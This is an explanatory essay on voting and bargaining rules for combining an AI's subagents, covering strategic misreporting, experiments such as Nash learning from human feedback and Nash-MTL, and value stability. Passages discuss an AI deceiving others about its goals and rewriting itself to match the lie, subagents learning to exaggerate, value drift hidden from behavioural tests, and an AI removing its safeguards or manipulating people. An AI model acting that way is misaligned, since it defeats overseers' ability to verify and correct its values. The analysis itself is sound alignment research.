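Subagents that use maximal lotteries also can't always hand over to an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. In the example of the three would-be leaders, with anarchy worth 0.2 to each, the maximal lottery always picks anarchy. No weighted sum with positive coefficients would pick it, because when the coefficients are scaled to sum to 1, anarchy scores 0.2 and the leader with the largest coefficient scores at least 1/3.

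## Can a subagent gain by misreporting what it wants?

So far we have assumed that the composite knows what each subagent wants. If it has to rely on their reports, they may have reason to lie. A rule is incentive-compatible if each subagent does best by reporting honestly. The strictest version, strategyproofness, requires honesty to be best whatever the others report.

Ngo thinks that whether a subagent can gain by misreporting what it wants should determine which rules subagents adopt. In general, an agent can only learn another's utilities by asking, and the answer may be false. A weighted sum of reported utilities is easy to manipulate. In the decision with weights of 60% and 40% and a compromise worth 0.7 to each, the minority can multiply all its reported utilities by ten. Its favourite then scores 4, ahead of 3.22 for the compromise and 0.6 for the majority's favourite. Ngo therefore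 expects subagents that can't guarantee one another's honesty to prefer a rule under which each does best by being honest.

According to Ngo, the best-known example is cutting a cake, where Alice cuts and Bob chooses a piece. Alice can guarantee herself half, by her own standards, by making two pieces she values equally, and Bob does best by taking the piece he prefers. A commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion of how moral theories might bargain, suggested using this method for votes. One delegate would sort the coming decisions into two piles, and another would choose which pile to control.

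Even here, a person can sometimes gain by being dishonest. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and she knows that Bob cares only about chocolate. She can put slightly more than half of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the piece with more chocolate, and Alice gets almost three quarters of the cake.

### Which rules are strategyproof?

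Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that very few rules for turning rankings into a lottery are strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting its ranking. Any strategyproof rule must work as if it first drew a simpler rule at random, where each simpler rule either counts only one voter's ballot or always picks from a fixed pair of options.

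Random dictatorship, also called random ballot, draws one ballot and picks its first choice. Another of Gibbard's examples draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Voters can't gain by lying under either rule. In the second, a false ranking of two options matters only if the rule draws those two, and then it can only help the one the voter likes less. But this rule can pick an option that everyone dislikes if it draws two bad ones. Gibbard showed that when there are at least three options, random dictatorship with a fixed chance for each voter is the only kind of rule under which voters can't gain by lying and no option is ever picked when everyone prefers some other. For a composite agent, those chances would naturally be the subagents' weights.

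Ngo's list of the simplest incentive-compatible procedures includes giving each subagent sole control over one type of decision, picking a subagent at random, and voting between two options. These closely resemble Gibbard's building blocks. Gibbard's theorem suggests that Ngo won't find much beyond them without accepting a condition weaker than strategyproofness.

Asking for utilities instead of rankings doesn't stop subagents from gaining by lying. In *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) give a simpler proof of a theorem that Hylland proved but never published. It says that with three or more options, any strategyproof rule that picks everyone's favourite whenever there is one must be a random dictatorship. Maximal lotteries and the Nash solution both pick a unanimous favourite, and neither is a random dictatorship, so a subagent can sometimes gain by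 lying under either rule. The same is true of any repaired version of maximal lottery-lotteries that always gives a result, picks unanimous favourites and otherwise follows the majority.

Dutta and colleagues found that the theorem doesn't hold if voters can't distinguish utilities closer together than some fixed amount, because other strategyproof rules then exist. This could apply to real subagents, whose precision is limited. But as the fixed amount shrinks towards zero, these rules approach random dictatorship wherever they converge.

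### The cost of random ballot

Random ballot uses only each subagent's first choice. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters and 1,001 options. Each voter has a different favourite, and all of them rank the remaining option second. Random ballot never picks that shared second choice. If it is worth 0.9 to everyone, and each voter values their own favourite at 1 and other people's favourites at 0, random ballot gives each voter an expected utility of 0.001 instead of 0.9. The 60% and 40% subagents lose their compromise in the same way. Gibbard proved that no strategyproof rule avoids this problem except a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always decides.

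Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, try to recover such compromises by adding negotiation. They imagine the moral theories a person finds plausible as delegations to a parliament, an idea Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

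In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. Delegates with 40% of the seats care only about human welfare and want pork pie. Another 30% also care about vertebrates and want linguine with clams, 10% care about all animals and want lentil curry, and 20% object only to pork. If every delegate voted for their first choice, pork pie would have a 40% chance of being chosen. Newberry and Ord expect negotiation to lead to the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

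But negotiation brings back the incentive to lie. A delegate who would happily eat curry can pretend to accept only pie. Ngo favours this kind of voting for disagreements about values, but admits that it encourages delegates to start from extreme positions to win larger concessions.

Newberry and Ord also worry that an option with hardly any support could win the lottery. They propose that the delegates believe a lottery will decide the outcome, while the option with the most votes actually wins. They can stipulate both this belief and honest reporting because their delegates are imaginary. Real subagents that learn from experience would eventually notice that the largest bloc always wins.

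### Lying in a majority vote

A subagent can gain by lying under maximal lotteries. In the evening example, Ambition has weight 1/3, Health 1/4 and Comfort 5/12, and honest reports give probabilities of 1/6 for work, 1/3 for exercise and 1/2 for sleep. If Ambition claims to like exercise best, exercise becomes the first choice of subagents with 7/12 of the total weight, so it is certain to win. If exercise is worth 0.5 to Ambition, the lie raises Ambition's expected utility from 1/3 to 1/2.

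That lie works only if Ambition likes exercise well enough. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, give an example in which the liar gains whatever its exact utilities are. In terms of the evening, it has five subagents of equal weight:

| Subagents | True ranking |
|---|---|
| Two | work, exercise, sleep |
| Two | exercise, sleep, work |
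| One | sleep, work, exercise |

The maximal lottery is 3/5 work, 1/5 exercise and 1/5 sleep. If one of the two subagents that like exercise best reports the last subagent's ranking instead of its own, the lottery becomes 1/5 work, 1/5 exercise and 3/5 sleep. The lie moves 2/5 of the probability from work, the liar's last choice, to sleep, its second choice. Exercise, its first choice, is as likely as before.

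Subagents could still gain by misreporting if the rule handled cycles differently. Brandt and colleagues proved that no randomized rule that always picks a Condorcet winner when one exists is strategyproof, if voters prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to produce the outcome they like better. The theorem applies to four or more options and any odd number of voters from five upwards.

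The proof uses two five-voter profiles without a Condorcet winner, each of which differs by one ballot from three profiles that have one. If no voter can gain by lying in any of these profiles, the rule must give options a, b and d a chance of 1/3 each in the first profile, and a, b and c a chance of 1/3 each in the second. But the two profiles also differ by only one ballot, and the voter who cast that ballot in the second profile prefers the first profile's lottery and can get it by lying.

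With three options and no tied majorities, one can avoid this by picking the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise giving each option a 1/3 chance. The tradeoff is that this rule ignores how large the majorities in a cycle are.

Voters can't always gain by lying. In their comparison of different versions of maximal lotteries, Brandl and colleagues proved that no voter can gain by lying when there is a Condorcet winner, if voters again prefer the lottery more likely to give them the better draw. When every option loses to some other and every possible ranking has at least one supporter, some voter can always gain by lying under the standard version. In simulations that treated all electorates of a given size as equally likely, the share of profiles in which some voter could gain by lying approached the share without a Condorcet winner as the number of voters grew, which is about a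 quarter with five options. The researchers expect a lower share in real elections.

The guarantee for Condorcet winners is weaker for subagents that maximize expected utility. Take three subagents of equal weight:

| Subagent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | work | exercise | sleep |
| Health | exercise | work | sleep |
| Comfort | sleep | exercise | work |

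Exercise is the Condorcet winner because it beats both work and sleep. If Ambition pretends to prefer sleep to exercise, it creates a cycle, and each activity gets a probability of 1/3. Ambition is then as likely to get work, which it prefers to exercise, as sleep, which it likes less. But if Ambition's utility is 1 for work, 0.1 for exercise and 0 for sleep, the lie raises its expected utility from 0.1 to about 0.37. So even when there is a Condorcet winner, a subagent can gain by misreporting if it cares how much better one option is than another.

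### Lying in a bargain

Under the Nash solution, multiplying all of one's utilities by ten achieves nothing, so a liar has to misstate how the options compare. In the 60% and 40% decision, with a disagreement point of 0, honest reports lead to the compromise. The majority can pull the result towards its own favourite by understating what the compromise is worth to it. If it claims a value r between 0.3 and 0.6, the composite picks the majority's favourite with probability

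0.6 − 0.4r/(1 − r)

and the compromise otherwise. The last two columns show the subagents' true expected utilities:

| Majority's claim | Result | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (honest) | Compromise | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 80% compromise, 20% majority's favourite | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 67% compromise, 33% majority's favourite | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 0.31 | 58% compromise, 42% majority's favourite | 0.83 | 0.41 |
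| 0.2 | 60% majority's favourite, 40% minority's | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The lie backfires if the majority reports a value below 0.3, because the compromise then looks worse for both sides than drawing lots between their favourites. The majority needs a fairly good idea of the minority's utilities to know how low a value it can safely report.

An honest minority never gets less than 0.4 here, because the Nash solution guarantees each subagent a minimum that doesn't depend on what utilities the others report, as long as these aren't negative. But if both sides lie, they can lose the compromise. If the majority claims that the compromise is worth 0.5 to it and the minority claims 0.45, the composite draws lots, and the majority gets 0.6 and the minority 0.4 when both could have had 0.7.

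The guarantee fails if subagents can also lie about what they would get without an agreement. Suppose the minority would get 0 but claims 0.8. The Nash solution then gives the minority's favourite a 60% chance and the compromise a 40% chance, so the minority gets 0.88 and the honest majority only 0.28. Such claims are risky, because if the majority also lies and claims 0.6, no lottery satisfies both claims, so bargaining fails and both get 0.

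The composite can avoid this by calculating the fallback itself, for example from random dictatorship, as a commenter in the *Polymath-style attack* discussion proposed. But a subagent can still gain by understating how much it values the compromise. If the majority claims that the compromise is worth 0.65 instead of 0.7, the probability of its favourite rises from about 12% to 20%.

Subagents can also misreport their attitudes to risk. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal weight and divide a cake. Alice's utility equals her share, while Bob is risk-averse and his utility is the square root of his share. The Nash solution gives Bob one third of the cake if both are honest, but half if he claims that his utility is linear too.

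Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian proved in 1979 that when two bargainers divide a single good and can't claim to enjoy risk, each does best by claiming linear utility, whatever the other claims. With equal weights, they split the good evenly regardless of their true attitudes to risk. In 1981 Joel Sobel extended the analysis to several goods and found that misreporting can lead to the division a market would produce if both sides started with equal budgets. So misreporting doesn't always waste resources, but it can leave the composite with no information about its subagents' attitudes to risk.

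If the composite can draw lots, Bob can lose by claiming linear utility, because the composite then ranks a coin toss for the whole cake as highly as an even split. The toss is worth 0.5 to Bob, less than the 0.58 he would get by being honest. To rule out the toss, he has to admit to being slightly risk-averse.

### Can subagents check each other's reports?

These lies work only if the other subagents can't see the liar's true utilities. The parts of one mind may have less privacy than two negotiators. For example, they may share memories, and the composite can watch what each part does when that part is in control. A subagent that understates how much it values a compromise would then also have to turn the compromise down when in control, so it would gain less from lying.

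Wei Dai proposed a method for separate AIs called secure joint construction, an idea he credited to Tim Freeman. One AI agrees to let a new AI replace it. Both sides monitor the construction, so the other side can verify which program the new AI runs. The old AI then hands over its resources and shuts down. If both programs contain explicit utility functions, the two sides can build a successor that combines them. Such a successor would also make it harder for either side to break the agreement later.

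Ngo replied that the method solves the problem only if the program contains an explicit utility function. If the program is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the other side can verify every number in it and still not know what it will pursue. Even an explicit utility function may not be enough, because an AI can lie about its goals and then change them to match the lie. It could claim that it gets very angry without cake, then use the joint construction to become an AI that does. It would gain from this if it valued the extra cake more than what it would lose by changing its goals.

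One response was to base the merger on each side's original goals, which a superintelligent AI might guess quite well from training records. Ngo doubted this, because an AI's ability to deceive grows along with its rival's ability to detect deception. An AI's behaviour when it was less intelligent isn't conclusive evidence either, since its goals may have genuinely changed or it may have become better at hiding them.

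Another commenter thought that AIs might find it useful to develop a way to reveal their internals to each other. The commenter compared this to the United States and the Soviet Union leaving some of each other's spies in place, so that if a radar gave a false alarm, the spies could report that no attack was under way. AIs that could reveal their internals would not need a rule like random ballot, which gives up good compromises in return for honesty.

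It is unclear how far any of this applies inside a single network. Joint construction requires separate programs, while subagents in one network may share most of their parameters. Many subagents may also be too simple to plan a lie. But Ngo argues that any goal that can learn from experience will develop strategies for winning conflicts with other goals. If exaggerating gets a subagent more of what it wants, training could reinforce the habit even if the subagent has no concept of lying.

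## What have experiments with these rules in AI systems shown?

Researchers have used both families of rules to train or compare neural networks. Most of these experiments combine human raters' preferences, the objectives of separate training tasks, or votes on which model is better. They don't combine goals that one agent already has, so they provide only indirect evidence about subagents.

### Training a language model to win comparisons

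Developers usually teach language models what people prefer through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters choose between pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score each answer so that the ones raters chose get higher scores. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. Because each answer has only one score, a reward model can't represent a cycle of preferences.

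*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another. The language model then learns to write answers that no rival model's answers would beat on average. A language model gives every possible answer a probability, so it is a lottery over answers. The training problem is therefore the game of majority margins with answers as the options, and its solution is a maximal lottery. "Nash" here refers to this game's Nash equilibrium, not the Nash bargaining solution.

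In practice the training only approximates a maximal lottery. At each step, the language model writes one answer, an opponent writes another, and the preference model's estimate serves as the reward. A penalty keeps the language model close to the starting model. In the version that worked best, the opponent was a mixture of the current and starting models.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarizing text, using another language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. The best model's summaries beat those of an RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons. The choice of opponent in training made a large difference. A model trained only against itself won 48.9% of comparisons with the RLHF model, and one trained only against the starting model won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues warn that comparing the two approaches this way isn't fair, because each relied on a different learned model of people's preferences,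 and one may have been better than the other.

They also give a hypothetical example with three types of people, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent. The first type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers answer 1 to answer 3, and the third prefers answer 3 to answer 2. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, a model that maximizes reward always gives answer 1. If they make up 34%, 33% and 33%, it always gives answer 2. The maximal lottery barely changes, giving answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32% in the first case and 33%, 33% and 34% in the second. But this stability depends on the majority preferences forming a cycle, since a maximal lottery still jumps when the majority shifts between two opposed groups.

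### Three favourite colours

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of whether such training reaches a maximal lottery, in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. They proved that the target of Nash learning from human feedback is exactly the maximal lottery if indifferent raters choose at random. They then trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 comparisons by invented voters, each between two randomly chosen colours.

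One copy learned through standard RLHF. Another learned through Self-Play Preference Optimization, a relative of Nash learning that samples several answers and rewards each one according to how many voters would prefer it to the others. The results were:

| Voters | Standard RLHF | Maximal lottery training |
|---|---|---|
| Three prefer blue to red, two prefer red to blue | Blue | Blue |
| Three rank blue, red, green; two rank red, green, blue | Red | Blue |
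| Three voters in a symmetric cycle | Green | About 1/3 each |

Adding green as an option made the RLHF model switch from blue to red, even though no voter had changed their mind about those two colours. This happened because RLHF behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another. With green included, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. In the cycle, all three colours have the same Borda score, so small chance differences in training determine which one the RLHF model always names.

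The result for blue is convincing because the theory predicts it for both methods. The cycle is a weaker test, because a model that had only learned to vary its answers would also produce the correct even split. Training also encouraged variety, since a tenth of each batch was an even sample of the three colours. A cycle with unequal margins would be more informative, because the correct split would be uneven. The two copies also differed in more than their voting rule. The maximal lottery copy trained for 30 passes and used the exact percentages of voters who preferred each colour, while the RLHF copy trained for four passes and used a learned reward model.

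These tests also use majority rule as the standard of success. If red and blue were the only options and voters cared only about their favourite, the Nash solution would name blue 60% of the time and red 40%, which would count as a failure in this experiment. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a language model after its initial training on text already resembles a random dictatorship, in which each writer has influence in proportion to how much they wrote. If so, training towards a maximal lottery replaces a roughly proportional rule with a majoritarian one.

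Other methods can also handle cycles. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) builds a weighted graph of people's preferences between answers and trains on that graph instead of a game.

### Judging language models

Maximal lotteries can also help decide which language model is best, because they avoid two problems with leaderboard scores. On the website LMArena, users compare answers from two models, and a leaderboard turns their votes into one score per model. Khalaf and colleagues, who proposed robust lotteries, point out that a model can win every pairwise comparison and still not get the top score. Near-duplicate models can also distort the scores, and developers often release several versions of the same model.

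When Khalaf and colleagues applied a maximal lottery to LMArena's votes, it put all the probability on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also split the votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. For the five pairs of models that the groups disagreed about most, two groups drawn at random in proportion to their size preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time. The best model overall therefore served some groups much worse than others.

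A robust lottery that protects against every possible mix of the four groups has these probabilities, according to Khalaf and colleagues:

- 36.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro
- 29.7% for DeepSeek R1
- 27.4% for Llama 4 Maverick
- 6.7% for Opus 4

On votes held back from the calculation, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served group and lowered it slightly in the best-served ones. They also generalized better, reducing the gap in win rates between the votes used for the calculation and the held-back votes from about 6% to about 2%. The same trade-off appeared in the HUMAINE dataset, where raters were grouped by ethnicity. If we think of the language groups as subagents, the maximal lottery neglects minorities in real data much as it does in invented examples.

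None of these experiments set out to measure whether a language model's own preferences are transitive. The summarization results of Munos and colleagues, in which PaLM 2 compared 14 models with one another, contain a little evidence. One model beat the other 13, so a maximal lottery would choose it with certainty. But three of the others form a cycle. PaLM 2 preferred the RLHF model to the model trained against itself 51.1% of the time, that model to a third 51.2% of the time, and the third to the RLHF model 51.0% of the time. Margins this small could easily be chance. The results also concern PaLM 2's judgement of summaries, which may be more or less consistent than whatever goals it has.

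### Bargaining over gradients

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known experiments with bargaining, in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*. They wanted one network to learn several tasks at once. Each task has a loss, which measures the network's errors, and a gradient, which shows how to change the network's parameters to reduce that loss fastest. The gradients often conflict, and the usual method of adding them up lets the task with the largest gradient dominate.

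Nash-MTL, a method from Navon and colleagues, treats each task as a bargainer. An agreement is a small, bounded change to the parameters, and a task's utility is how much that change would reduce its loss. The disagreement point is leaving the parameters unchanged, so the rule picks the change that maximizes the product of the tasks' gains.

Suppose changing one parameter by 1 reduces task A's loss by 10, and changing another by 1 reduces task B's loss by 1. Adding the gradients and taking a step of length 1 reduces A's loss by 9.95 and B's by only 0.10. The Nash solution changes both parameters equally, so a step of the same length reduces the losses by 7.07 and 0.71. Measuring A's loss in different units wouldn't change the Nash step.

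In general, the solution is a weighted sum of the gradients in which each task's weight is 1 divided by its gain. A task's weight falls if other tasks' gradients improve its performance and rises if they worsen it.

The table gives the average performance of one shared network, compared with training a separate network for each task:

| Benchmark | Adding up the losses | Nash-MTL | Best other method |
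|---|---|---|---|
| 11 properties of molecules (QM9) | 178% worse | 62% worse | 77% worse |
| Three tasks on indoor images (NYUv2) | 5.6% worse | 4.0% better | 0.8% better |
| Two tasks on street images (Cityscapes) | 22.6% worse | 6.8% worse | 5.9% worse |

In a fourth test, a simulated robot learned ten tasks, such as opening a window. It succeeded 91% of the time with Nash-MTL, compared with 90% with ten separate networks and 49% with a plain shared network. But each training episode took 40.7 seconds instead of 7.3. Recalculating the coefficients only once every 100 steps cut this to 7.9 seconds, with a success rate of 87%.

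Much of the benefit seems to come from ignoring scale. On the molecules, a much simpler method that also ignores scale, but doesn't consider how the gradients interact, did 78% worse than separate networks, which was still better than most of the more elaborate methods. Bargaining did better than this simpler method, so the product also helps.

The method also solves a new bargaining problem at every training step, with the current network as the disagreement point. As in the example of Alice, Bob and the job in California, the outcome of repeated bargains can differ from that of one bargain over the whole plan. Navon and colleagues prove only that, under certain assumptions, training approaches a point where no small change would help every task. There can be many such points, and where the network starts affects which one it reaches.

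### Later versions and language models

Later work has generalized the bargaining. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) introduced unequal weights, for cases where some tasks matter only because they help with another. In *Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* (2026), each task's coefficient is its weight divided by its gain. The same formula gives the coefficients in the weighted sum that a couple like Alice and Bob could use to make their decisions. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) found that rescaling the coefficients to sum to 1 makes training much more stable.

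*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) changes the disagreement point. It divides the network's parameters between several players, each of which first adjusts its own share to reduce its own loss. The point where they settle becomes the disagreement point for a bargain over the whole network. This fallback is more principled than leaving the parameters unchanged because it reflects what each player could achieve by competing.

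*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) comes closest to bargaining between parts of one agent. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each input. The method merges experts by treating each as a bargainer, with a vector of parameters in place of a task's gradient. But an expert needn't have goals of its own, so it falls short of being a subagent.

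Bargaining over gradients is harder in large language models because storing a full gradient for every objective takes too much memory, as *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) points out. The paper also found that conflicts between languages are concentrated in a few layers, which suggests that bargaining might be needed only there.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested Nash-MTL and eight other methods on small language models that had to solve mathematics problems correctly, concisely and clearly. On two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy under Nash-MTL fell by at least 10 percentage points from its peak as the answers became shorter and clearer. On Qwen3-1.7B, however, Nash-MTL improved accuracy, conciseness and clarity, while accuracy under a plain weighted sum of the three objectives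 fell 20 points from its peak. These figures come from single training runs.

The losses on Qwen2.5 are possible even though each Nash-MTL update is supposed to help every objective, because that guarantee covers only one small step with exact gradients, and language models learn from noisy estimates. Lu and Jiang also found that one objective could suffer even when the gradients didn't strongly conflict, which leaves little conflict for a bargain over gradients to resolve. The objectives did compete, though. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 53.5% accuracy when trained for accuracy alone, but only 35.9% when trained on a weighted sum of all three objectives.

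### Comparing the rules on the same data

None of these studies tests both a maximal lottery and the Nash solution on the same data. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) comes closest, comparing a maximal lottery with a weighted sum. In it, several agents each train a model on their own preferences while keeping it close to a weighted geometric mean of the models they observe. If the agents judge answers against a fixed standard, they end up maximizing a weighted sum of their rewards. If they instead judge answers against one another's current answers, their combined model, averaged over time, is approximately a maximal lottery.

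In one example, the agents have weights of 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8 and choose between three answers:

| Agent | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (weight 1/4) | 6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Second and third (3/8 each) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The weighted sum picks A, which scores 1.5 against 0.75 for B. The maximal lottery picks B. It treats preferences as probabilities, so the first agent's preference for A can't exceed 100%, which is 0.5 above an even chance, or 0.125 after weighting. The other two agents prefer B to A 73% of the time, which is 0.23 above an even chance, or a larger 0.17 after weighting. Vojnović doesn't calculate the Nash solution, but it chooses A 25% of the time and B 75% if the disagreement point is each agent's worst answer.

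Vojnović's experiment with language models tested only the weighted sum. Three copies of a small model each learned to favour a different quality in answers that people had rated. On prompts where unequal weights changed which answer should win, their combined model after 25 rounds favoured the answer with the higher weighted sum 94% of the time in one set-up and 93% in another. An agent can gain influence over the weighted sum by inflating its rewards, as a dishonest subagent can, but its influence on the maximal lottery stays bounded.

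## Which rule keeps an AI's values stable as the AI changes?

Further training can shift the weights of an AI's subagents, learning can give them new beliefs, and an AI that can edit itself or choose its own training data can strengthen some of its goals and remove others. For the AI's values to be stable, a small change in the subagents should not cause a large change in behaviour, and the composite agent should not want to overturn its own decisions or delete its own goals.

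### Small shifts in weight

Near a tie between two opposed subagents, the maximal lottery flips from one favourite to the other, while the Nash shares move only as far as the weights do. The evening of work, exercise and sleep is more complicated. Call the weights of Ambition, Health and Comfort A, H and C. As long as each is below one half, the majorities form a cycle and the maximal lottery works out to

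p(work) = 1 − 2C, p(exercise) = 1 − 2A, p(sleep) = 1 − 2H

Suppose training gradually moves weight from Ambition to Comfort while Health stays at 25%. The Nash column assumes that second choices are worth almost nothing and that the disagreement point is zero:

| Ambition's weight | Comfort's weight | Maximal lottery (work, exercise, sleep) | Nash solution (work, exercise, sleep) |
|---|---|---|---|
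| 33% | 42% | 16%, 34%, 50% | 33%, 25%, 42% |
| 29% | 46% | 8%, 42%, 50% | 29%, 25%, 46% |
| 26% | 49% | 2%, 48%, 50% | 26%, 25%, 49% |
| 24% | 51% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 24%, 25%, 51% |
| 5% | 70% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 5%, 25%, 70% |

Within the cycle, the maximal lottery's probabilities change smoothly but twice as fast as the weights. Oddly, exercise becomes more likely as Comfort gains weight, even though Comfort likes it least. When Comfort passes one half, sleep becomes the Condorcet winner, and its probability jumps from 50% to 100% and stays there. In general, a Condorcet winner remains the winner after any transfer of weight smaller than half its narrowest margin, because each point that moves from its supporters to its opponents reduces the margin by two.

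Brandt notes that the set of maximal lotteries changes continuously with the voters' preferences. When two opposed subagents are exactly tied, every lottery over their favourites is maximal, so the set connects the two extremes. But a composite agent that has to pick one lottery still jumps from one subagent's favourite to the other's as the balance between them crosses the tie.

The Nash solution can also stay the same over a range of weights. In the decision with weights of 60% and 40%, it chooses the compromise with certainty until the majority's weight w reaches 0.7. Above that, the majority's favourite gets probability (w − 0.7)/0.3, which rises continuously from 0 to 1. If the disagreement point is fixed, a small shift in weights can't make any subagent's expected utility jump, because only one set of expected utilities maximizes the product.

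Lee and colleagues find similar smoothness when a composite takes a weighted geometric mean of its subagents' probability distributions. They also prove that if a composite can be split into subagents that all gain from belonging to it, then so can any composite close enough to it.

Majority rule benefits a developer whose intended values have 75% of the weight, because small shifts in weight don't change the AI's behaviour. But the composite behaves exactly the same when those values have 51%, so behavioural tests give no warning before their weight falls below half and the other subagent's preferences prevail. Under Nash bargaining, tests can detect the drift earlier because the composite more often makes choices that favour the other subagent.

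### After the draw

A maximal lottery runs into trouble as soon as the composite draws from it. The original weights for the evening came from Brandt's profile of twelve voters, in which every possible result has a majority against it:

| Draw | Probability | What a majority would rather do | Votes for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1/6 | Sleep | 8 to 4 |
| Exercise | 1/3 | Work | 9 to 3 |
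| Sleep | 1/2 | Exercise | 7 to 5 |

If the draw gives work, eight voters prefer sleep, which is enough to overturn the result under majority rule. Switching to sleep doesn't settle the matter, because seven voters then want exercise. Brandl and colleagues point out that a maximal lottery picks one option with certainty exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. So, apart from ties, whenever the rule needs chance, some majority will object to whatever the draw gives.

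The composite could forbid switching and allow only a fresh draw from the same lottery. A fresh draw offers no advantage by the rule's method of comparison, because the lottery ties on average with each option in it. But subagents that vote by expected utility may still prefer to draw again. If work is worth less than 0.6 to Comfort, both Comfort and Health would vote for a fresh draw, and together they have eight votes.

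The subagent that loses a draw under Nash bargaining also wants to escape the result. Suppose two opposed subagents have weights of 51% and 49%, and the draw favours the smaller one. The larger would gain from another draw, but the smaller has no reason to agree to one, and under a bargain the larger can't overturn the result by a vote. The result is at risk only if the loser can force a deadlock and would do better in the deadlock than under the result. This can happen because the Nash solution keeps each subagent above the disagreement point in expectation, but not in every result. If the composite can divide time between the subagents or choose a compromise, it can avoid having a loser.

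In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo asks what could make agreements between subagents binding when nobody outside enforces them. Later versions of an agent may face great pressure to break earlier versions' commitments, especially if those versions were badly mistaken. The earlier versions would also usually have been too unsophisticated to predict whether their successors would keep the deal, so the agent can't argue that it got the deal only because someone predicted it would comply.

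Ngo's tentative answer is self-trust. If an agent breaks its past self's commitments, it has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Many agents might therefore settle on a habit of keeping commitments. Ngo presents this as a hope and leaves open whether the habit would be stable.

Suppose two equal subagents toss a coin every evening, and the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. A loser who seizes the evening gets 1 now, but afterwards the two deadlock and get nothing. If the loser honours the toss, each later evening is worth 1/2 to it on average. If each evening counts δ times as much as the one before, honouring the toss is better when δ/(2(1 − δ)) > 1, that is, when δ > 2/3. This suggests that fairly patient subagents would keep a routine bargain. In a single irreversible decision, the loser has no later evenings at stake, so self-trust is weakest where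 a broken promise would do the most damage.

Waiting until everyone knows who has won doesn't solve the problem either, because some deals benefit everyone only while the parties share the same uncertainty. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes this point about agreements on the future after advanced AI.

### When the AI can rewrite itself

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies which properties of an agent persist over time and calls this persistence tiling. Demski argues that the designers of a highly intelligent AI have to give it good properties at the start and also ensure that it has no motive to remove its safeguards, either by modifying itself or by manipulating people.

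To test whether a rule for combining subagents tiles, we can let a composite choose its successor's weights. Suppose one subagent has weight 0.99 and the other 0.01, each wants only its own option, and both get nothing if they disagree. Under majority rule, the large subagent already gets its way every time, so it loses nothing by deleting the small one, and it gains if there is any chance the weights would otherwise shift.

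Under Nash bargaining, a successor that gives the small subagent weight v also gives it a share v of the decisions. The composite therefore maximizes

v^0.01 × (1 − v)^0.99

As with the cake, the best share equals the weight, so v = 0.01 and the composite chooses the weights it already has. The small subagent keeps 1% of the decisions, or three or four evenings a year, however often the composite rewrites itself.

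That 1% may not look stable to an outside observer, though. Under the Nash solution, giving the small subagent one evening in a hundred ranks as highly as a single draw that gives it permanent control with probability 1%. If many identical AIs each held such a draw, about 99 in 100 would lose the minority value completely. Anyone who wants every AI to keep that value would have to rule out draws for permanent control.

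Members of a majority can safely delete a minority only if their majority lasts. Suppose the three subagents of the original evening vote on deleting Ambition, whose weight would then pass to the other two in proportion to theirs. Comfort would have 5/8 of the weight, so the composite would sleep every evening. Comfort votes for the deletion and Ambition votes against it. Health currently gets exercise a third of the time and sleep half the time. If sleep is worth 0.5 to Health, the present arrangement gives it about 0.58, so it votes to keep Ambition. If sleep is worth 0.8, certain sleep is better than the present 0.73, and the deletion passes by eight votes to four. Comfort can then delete Health on its own. A cycle protects the subagents only as long as no two of them agree on a change that harms the third.

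Bargaining protects a minority only while the disagreement point does. If two opposed subagents divide one unit, the first gets

d₁ + w₁(1 − d₁ − d₂)

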